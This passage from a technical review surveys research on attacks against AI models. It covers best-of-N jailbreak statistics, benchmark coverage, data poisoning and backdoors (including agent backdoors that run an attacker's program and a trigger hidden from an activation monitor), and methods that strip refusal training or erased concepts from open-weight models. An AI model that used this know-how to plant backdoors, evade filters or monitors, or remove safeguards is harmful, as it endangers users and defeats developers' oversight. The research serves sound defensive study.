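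Repeated attempts are often not independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than independence predicts. Requests usually differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the success rate after 500 attempts levels off at 50% instead of approaching 100%.

Researchers disagree about how the chances of success are distributed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, whereas *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal one and disputes earlier findings that success follows a clean power law in the number of attempts. Both distributions can fit the same small test yet give different forecasts for thousands of attempts, so measuring at the number of attempts that matters is safer than extrapolating.

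Repeated attempts may also duplicate one another. If the software always picks the most probable token, sending the same prompt 500 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses as a quick check that the attempts were "genuinely different". Attackers are more likely to succeed than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and less likely if the operator closes their accounts after the tenth attempt.

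A judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts, just as an attacker's successes do. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts, even if every reply is harmless. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time according to a judge model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 selected replies they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

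The success rates of two attacks are comparable only if both had the same number of tries. In another of their experiments, one attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than a second attack's, but 50 points lower after they changed the number of answers each was allowed. They also changed the structure of one search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, records queries, time and computation, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it until it works.

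### Trustworthiness benchmarks and their gaps

Broad benchmarks test models on several topics at once. DecodingTrust, which Boxin Wang and colleagues published in 2023, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight topics, including toxicity, privacy and several kinds of robustness. TrustLLM, published in 2024, tested 16 language models on six topics. Some of the TrustLLM researchers later built TrustGen.

These benchmarks are good at showing, for example, that a model handles dangerous requests well but personal data badly. They are much weaker evidence of how well a model resists attackers. The hostile inputs DecodingTrust used on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came largely from attacks on other models. TrustGen can generate new test cases, which a model is less likely to have memorised, but they are not adjusted to get past a particular defence. A high score therefore supports a claim about ordinary use and familiar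 attacks, while a low score is a reason to investigate further.

More specialised security benchmarks also leave gaps. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks from 932 papers into a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. Its six columns are the layers of defence that an attack gets around. The researchers checked which of the 24 cells the public benchmarks test. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, covers four cells, two of them partially. AgentDojo and the similar InjecAgent both cover the same two other cells. Three more benchmarks cover no additional cells. No benchmark in the audit tests attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal, which raises the cost of running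 it.

Coverage may be better than six cells out of 24 suggests. Those six contain about 80% of the attack types in the grid, because researchers have concentrated on the same areas as the benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues reject the 80% figure because popular research topics aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones. That is a fair point, but giving every cell equal weight is arbitrary too. Their sorting is also rough, since the grid lists no attacks that steal information through planted instructions, yet they credit AgentDojo and InjecAgent with testing them. They work for a security company, Palo Alto Networks, and they looked only at public benchmarks and at attacks on finished models. The audit's most useful finding seems to be that service disruption goes untested, which is true however the cells are weighted.

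Coverage does not measure how strong the tests are. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are weak, but its tasks and its automatic checks of what the agent did are still valuable, so Nasr and colleagues kept them and replaced the attacks.

### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of this research could pass without meaningful progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They worry about vague definitions in problems involving training data as well as harmful answers. For instance, a model may be able to recount the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it was trained on reviews and fan discussions, so it is unclear what would count as showing that the book was in the training data, or as removing the book's influence.

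Solutions are harder to find for language models because earlier ones relied on limits to how much an input could be altered. For image classifiers, researchers could sometimes prove that no alteration below a certain size would change the answer, whereas defences for language models rest on trial and error. A proper study of poisoning would train one model with the poisoned data and one without, but a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders who repeat an experiment may be testing a different system.

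Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their own argument. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They partly accept this, and suggest that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance the science. For the second aim they recommend small, formally defined problems, because a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. Another reply is that several imperfect safeguards together may make failures rare enough. They agree that this protects users, but object that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated and secret systems.

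Results since early 2025 give the least support to the part of this argument about finding attacks. Automated search now breaks many defences, although people still find attacks that it misses. Definition is also less of a problem for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because it is easier to check whether an injection succeeded. The complaint about closed systems still holds. A company can run adaptive tests on its own service, but outsiders can't confirm the result unless they get the same version and safeguards, and enough attempts.

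## What can an attacker do by tampering with the training data?

A developer who pretrains a model on web text relies on the writing of strangers, some of whom may have written it to influence models trained on it. The kettle manufacturer's page is a mild example of this, which is called data poisoning. The page would sway the model's answers to everyone, whereas a backdoor affects them only when its trigger is present, which makes it harder to notice. Neither attack requires access to the model, which may not exist yet when the attacker publishes the text.

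### How outsiders reach the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to tamper with training data. Publishers of large datasets often release only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the files later. Some of the domain names in those addresses have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put different files there. Dataset builders also copy sites such as Wikipedia at particular times, so an attacker can edit a page just before they copy it. The edit ends up in the dataset even if a moderator soon reverts it. At the time, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who wrote the paper, knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

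Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They posted nothing on real sites. They swapped planted comments into copies of crawled pages and ran the pages through the public tools that prepare Dolma 3. The chance that planted text gets from a crawled page into the training data is a product of three measured shares:

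$$P = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the training data from 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share. To get 250 planted pages into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, but would post only about 6,300 comments because most of those pages have no comment section.

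These figures are probably too favorable to the attacker. A page with a comment section may also have a moderator or a spam filter, and companies may crawl and clean the web differently. Graf and colleagues found that one route, planting advertisements, would fail because crawled pages don't include the advertisements' text.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the total loss over all documents, clean and poisoned:

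$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d \in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell(d;\theta) + \sum_{d \in D_{\text{poison}}} \ell(d;\theta)$$

Suppose every poisoned document contains a rare phrase followed by gibberish. The model can reduce the second sum by learning to predict gibberish after that phrase. Because the phrase doesn't occur in the clean documents, learning this response hardly affects the first sum, and training on those documents does little to undo it.

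An ordinary test only measures the loss on inputs without the trigger, so a backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one. Testers could find the backdoor by trying an input that contains the trigger, but they have no reason to try it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle several kinds of content, lists triggers as varied as faint patterns in images, particular words, whole sentences and writing styles.

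A backdoor can also be hard to detect inside the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose pretraining data contained a harmless Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Simple classifiers applied to its activations labelled the text as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal ran through a part of the activations that the model doesn't normally use to represent language, so a monitor looking for signs of French would have missed it.

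### 250 documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large models are safer, using 72 models trained from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the data, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

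The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 20 tokens per weight, so the poisoned share of their data was tiny:

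$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{13 \text{ billion} \times 20} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

For a model with 600 million weights, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens. This share was over 20 times larger, but the attack worked about equally well.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. The Llama model still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

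Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could explain why the extra clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The poison probably also stays effective because the trigger doesn't appear in the clean data.

The number 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, and current leading models probably have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

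### Poison that survived later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test on a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then trained the models to act as command-line agents through example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning, using only clean data. They counted the attack as successful if the agent issued a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

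They used two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could turn up in the victim's own requests, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. These are the success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
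| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure therefore means that in about 92% of test cases, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. If every test case had an independent 50.9% chance on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 32. The remaining cases must be ones in which the trigger rarely or never works. Results also varied between runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger.

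The agents otherwise looked normal. After pretraining, poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the rare-string tasks, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

The results depended heavily on the form of the poison. The table shows results for documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Sample conversations that demonstrated the link reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't correct a false "fact". This is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

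They also tested much smaller amounts of poisoned data, with the rare string and the largest model. The smallest amount was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study.

| | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Hu and colleagues, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | About 500,000 |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | A particular command |
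| Time of measurement | After pretraining | After all later training |
| Result | Worked at every model size | 1.4% of test cases over 32 tries |

In both studies, a few hundred thousand tokens left a measurable trace, but the success rates can't be compared because the behaviours, the measures and the later training all differ. The 1.4% also comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. Every model in Hu and colleagues' study trained on the same amount of data, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the experiment can't show which matters.

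The studies together also do not show that 250 documents could take over an agent. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens to get the 92% result, over 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues used, and did not test the ordinary-text trigger with fewer.

In their experiments, larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite when the poison had no trigger and only favoured one company over a rival. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the poison raised the preference for the attacker's company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. In a model with 65 million weights, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. One possible reason is that a general bias affects ordinary answers, so later training can reduce it, whereas behaviour that needs a trigger never appears during that training. The two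 studies also measured different things in different models.

### Poisoned image generators

Backdoors work in image generators too. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes how researchers used poisoned captions and pictures to tie a trigger word to an image of their choice. In a more recent attack, EvilEdit, the attacker changes a small number of weights directly and needs no training data. Checking the data can't detect this attack, which puts people who download a model from a stranger at risk.

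*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the best-known poisoning attack on image generators, needs no secret trigger. It alters pictures so slightly that a dog still looks like a dog to people, but an image generator trained on them learns features of a cat. About 100 such pictures in the training data made SDXL, a popular open model at the time, draw the wrong thing 85% of the time when asked for the poisoned concept. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy". Poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, degraded the model's pictures of everything.

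So few poisoned pictures could matter because most concepts are rare. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions. The number of poisoned pictures needed still grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept, and was about 2% of that number in one model. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic, or 600,000 pictures, so at 2% an attacker would need at least 12,000. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoors need a constant number of poisoned examples, because a rare trigger has no ordinary examples to counteract the poison, as a common word does.

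### Does artists' protective poison last?

Shan and colleagues offered Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies that ignore requests not to scrape their work. Several of the same researchers had also built *Glaze* (2023), which makes it harder to fine-tune a model to copy one artist's style. By June 2025 people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

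The artist now poisons the data, and the company training the model is the defender. At first the artists seemed to have the advantage. Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, assuming that the company knew how the tool worked. A filter for pictures with unusually high loss caught 47% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Removing the pictures it caught reduced the attack's success by less than 5%, because 159 of the 300 poisoned pictures remained, which was enough for the attack to work. Checking whether captions matched pictures did no better, and replacing every caption with a machine-written one barely helped.

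This did not last, because the alterations can now be detected. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the publicly available tools to protect a large number of pictures and trained a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed also learns what the alteration looks like and removes it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that using Glaze and Nightshade on the same picture makes the alteration easier to detect.

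*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that a company can remove many kinds of image protection by giving an ordinary image-editing model a simple text instruction, and that this works better than purpose-built attacks.

Updating the protection has not solved this. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested version 2.0 of Glaze on a cartoonist's work and found more visible marks but no better protection. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a "first-mover disadvantage", in which the artist has to choose the alteration before publishing and anyone can attack it later with newer tools. The *Glaze* paper had already warned that the protection would be hard to make future-proof.

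Some newer protections fare better in tests. Zhang and colleagues list a few, such as StyleGuard and AntiPure, that are designed to withstand attempts to remove the protection from a picture. *Copying As Defense* (2026) argues that protection can still be worthwhile if its makers specify which model and which misuse it works against. That seems reasonable, since even a removable mark takes effort to remove, and a careless scraper may not bother. But an artist who needs a picture to stay protected for years shouldn't rely on such a mark.

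Protective poison for computer code may also be harder to remove. *Train in Vain* (2026) alters programs so that they still run but make poor training material. Models fine-tuned on a dataset with only 10% poison performed worse than before fine-tuning, even after an attempt to clean the data. A detector trained on examples of the poison by someone who knew the method still flagged too much ordinary code.

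### Keeping poison out of the data

The detector that beat Nightshade is somewhat reassuring for developers of ordinary models, but its makers could use a public tool to generate as many poisoned examples as they wanted. A malicious attacker is unlikely to release such a tool.

**Provenance checks** confirm where data came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues added support for integrity checks to the most popular dataset downloader. The publisher of a list of web addresses includes a short fingerprint of each file, and the downloader rejects any file that no longer matches. An attacker can't realistically make a different file with the same fingerprint, but can get around the check by planting the poison before the publisher makes the list. Carlini and colleagues also proposed copying sites such as Wikipedia in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo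 bad edits. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time, but they did not test these ideas.

**Filtering** has to be almost perfect. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that catches 99% of the poison still fails against an attacker who plants 25,000. Standard quality filters aren't designed to detect poison, and in Graf and colleagues' experiment they let through planted comments nearly as often as real ones (5.5% versus 7.2%). Hu and colleagues think their poison would be hard to filter because it reads like ordinary documentation, but they added it to a dataset that had already been cleaned, so it was never filtered.

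Researchers have tested filters against poison designed to evade them, as in the tests on Nightshade and on poisoned code. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested its poison against defenders who did not know the attack and "oracle" defenders who knew both its method and its target. One defence had a language model rewrite every answer in the dataset. The paper's main finding is that poison can survive defences that work only on the data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle both images and text, ranks examples by six measurements of how the model processes them. Removing the suspicious examples as a group disrupted the attacks, but no single measurement tracked every attack equally well.

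**Deduplication** removes repeated documents. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because it compared whole documents, and the planted comments were on different pages. Poisoned documents need little special design to evade it, since documents with varied wording aren't duplicates.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes **rewriting** as a defence, in which a language model paraphrases the training data. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed gibberish and other odd strings but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. A faithful paraphrase preserves meaning, so rewriting should work worst on poison that states a falsehood in plain prose. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of poison also survives later training best.

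### Finding or removing it afterwards

**Trigger search** looks for the backdoor in a finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a model to reproduce poisoned text it has memorised, then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a fifth.

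The scanner mainly finds fixed triggers. It may miss triggers that vary, or backdoors trained to ignore text that only resembles the trigger, though this is a warning rather than a test result. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also notes that varying triggers remain hard to detect. The ordinary-text trigger in Hu and colleagues' study varies in this way, and it worked just as well on examples that were not in the poisoned data.

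A search for a backdoor trigger can also come close without finding one that works. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to a known trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. These phrases give an investigator a useful hint, but an ordinary test of them would have found nothing wrong.

**Influence-based removal**, which the Arlington dissertation used to repair summarisers, finds the training examples behind the bad behaviour and makes the model unlearn them. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to models with about 400 million weights. For a training example $z$ and a trusted example $v$, the estimated influence is

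$$I(z,v) = -\nabla \ell(v)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

where each $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss on that example, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves. A large positive value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the model worse on $v$. The method averages this over 1,000 clean documents to pick out the examples worth checking. With an approximation that avoids computing $H$ in full, scoring takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

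This method suits poison that makes a summariser misbehave on ordinary articles. A backdoor seems harder to detect, because trusted examples don't contain the trigger and the poison may barely change how the model handles them. Pretraining data is also vastly larger. Nightshade again comes closest to a test on evasive poison. In it, a search for pictures with unusual gradients found fewer than 32% of the poisoned ones.

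**Continued training on clean data** is the remedy that takes the least extra work, since developers do it anyway. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, an image generator poisoned with 500 pictures still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones. Hu and colleagues designed their poison to survive later training, and their main result hardly changed, going from 92.0% after the first stage of that training to 92.7% after the last.

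More specialised training may remove backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are being disturbed. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

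## Which safeguards are trained into a model, and how easily are they removed?

Continued training can weaken a backdoor, but it can also remove a safeguard that the developer trained into the model. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try this, and for an open-weight model that means anyone who downloads it.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the most common trained-in safeguard. Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests using the same methods that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, recounts the argument that safety fine-tuning is a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

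In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless and nobody intended that effect. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) cites another early result, in which 100 malicious examples were enough to undo refusals.

Models released since then have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, from ordinary fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant specific and convincing help. A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Those models had at most 8 billion weights, but in a smaller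 test, a 70-billion-weight model scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why a little further training is enough to remove safeguards. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that gets through them without refusing tends to keep answering. It also depends on a small share of the weights. And because pretraining used far more data, further training quickly pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

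These explanations don't account for the damage done by harmless examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one possible reason in *Safety Offset Learning*. They reworded harmless questions so that a model was more likely to refuse them, and paired them with the original harmless answers. Training on these pairs rewards the model for answering where it would have refused, just as training on harmful examples does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then averaged 2.82 on a standard set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). It averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary questions and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples. A moderation model flagged none of the reworded examples.

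The damage to the model's safeguards depended on what it could learn from the examples. Wang and colleagues made two datasets that the model initially refused about equally often (91% and 94%). After training on the first, the model complied with 69% of harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the second. The alterations in the second dataset followed a fixed pattern, which the model could probably learn to ignore without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

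Fine-tuning on harmless data did very little damage in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the 2023 finding. Hossain and colleagues found damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they reported the most harmful result from their search over settings. Someone adapting a model for everyday work wouldn't be looking for the worst settings and would probably see less damage.

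### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training uses the worst-case measure of robustness as a training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\right]$$

The inner step searches for the permitted input $x'$ on which the model performs worst with its current weights $\theta$. The outer step then adjusts the weights to improve performance on that input. Training repeats both steps many times. For text, the search covers only a tiny part of the set of permitted inputs $A(x)$, so the model may still fail on attacks the search missed.

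Latent adversarial training, which can also help to remove backdoors, disturbs the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of the prompt. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, goes a step further and lets the simulated attacker change the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[L_{\text{refuse}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

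Here $a$ is a short fine-tuning attack drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ are the weights after the attack. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is high if the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high if the model loses its ordinary abilities. The formula averages over attacks, whereas adversarial training uses the maximum, so even perfect training would protect only against attacks like those in $\mathcal{A}$.

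Hossain and colleagues included a published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from failing to follow the answer format.

SEAM, another defence, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It trains the model so that the weight changes that improve harmful answers are opposite to those that improve ordinary answers. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers should therefore end up with one that is bad at everything.

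Both defences are designed against attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead edited the weights to remove the internal signal that leads to a refusal, which requires no training. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to three sets of requests before and after the edit.

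| Requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

An attack counted as successful here if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on a given request, so a single edited model would succeed less often. But ten versions chosen in advance using other requests still achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR held up better than SEAM, but the TAR-defended model gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, four times as many as the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues also trained models against their own edit, which reduced its success by 10–20%.

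Hossain and colleagues retrained three models with each of seven published defences and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They cite an observation that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. This may explain why the published results looked better.

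### Circuit Breakers and unlearning

Circuit Breakers try to scramble the model's processing of harmful material. Training adds small adapters to several layers. It keeps the activations for harmless examples close to the originals and pushes those for harmful examples to be at right angles to the originals:

$$h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{harmful}}) \approx 0$$

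In the twelve-defence study, crafted inputs defeated Circuit Breakers every time, and fine-tuning defeats it too. Hossain and colleagues tested an extended version, which reached a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used Circuit Breakers to suppress biology knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. It worked well at first, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon made it ineffective. A user could therefore remove the safeguard without any dangerous data, or even by accident.

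Unlearning aims to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that texts on the unwanted subject produce activations close to a random vector, while activations for other texts stay the same. The model then performs badly on the subject, but it recovers quickly when fine-tuned. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an untouched model did. A model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to reach that level as one that had never seen the medical passages in its training data.

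### Concepts erased from image generators

Developers use similar methods to stop image generators from drawing nudity, weapons or a particular artist's style. Most of these concept-erasure methods fine-tune part of the denoising network or weaken the connections through which a word influences the picture. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that they mostly change how text steers the image, and that attackers have recovered erased concepts without a text prompt. A model that no longer responds to a concept's name may therefore still be able to draw it.

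Fine-tuning can also bring back the response to the name. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, and then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns reappeared in a basic test and under a stronger attack, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Basic test | Stronger attack |
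|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

Most methods became weaker after the fine-tuning, even though the new pictures had nothing to do with guns. However, a third attack's success rate against ESD fell from 47% to 24%.

Li and colleagues, who developed SHACE, found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves some attention heads (components that determine which parts of the input influence each other) largely unchanged. In an erased model, fine-tuning tends to move these heads back towards their original outputs. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and stores the erasure elsewhere. Without this protection, guns reappeared in 34% of basic tests after fine-tuning.

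Their own comparison casts some doubt on this explanation. When they protected 30 random heads instead, the basic rate rose only from 2% to 4% and the stronger attack's rate from 34% to 42%, about the same increases as for SHACE. Choosing the stable heads seems to have made the original erasure more thorough, but not more lasting. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods offer any guarantee against someone who fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

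### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If trained models keep what they have learned, developers can try to filter unwanted information out of the pretraining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. This filtering targets accurate information that the developer doesn't want the model to have, whereas filters against poisoning look for planted text.

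O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two technical terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and put some back. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

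The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge.

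Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text and misses short unwanted passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they filtered whole documents, the difference in computation was about 30 times.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

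| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The benefit of suppression grew with model size, from 3 to 20 times the figure for document filtering alone. But even 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. These numbers are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the models were much smaller and because predicting medical papers is a different test from answering specialist questions.

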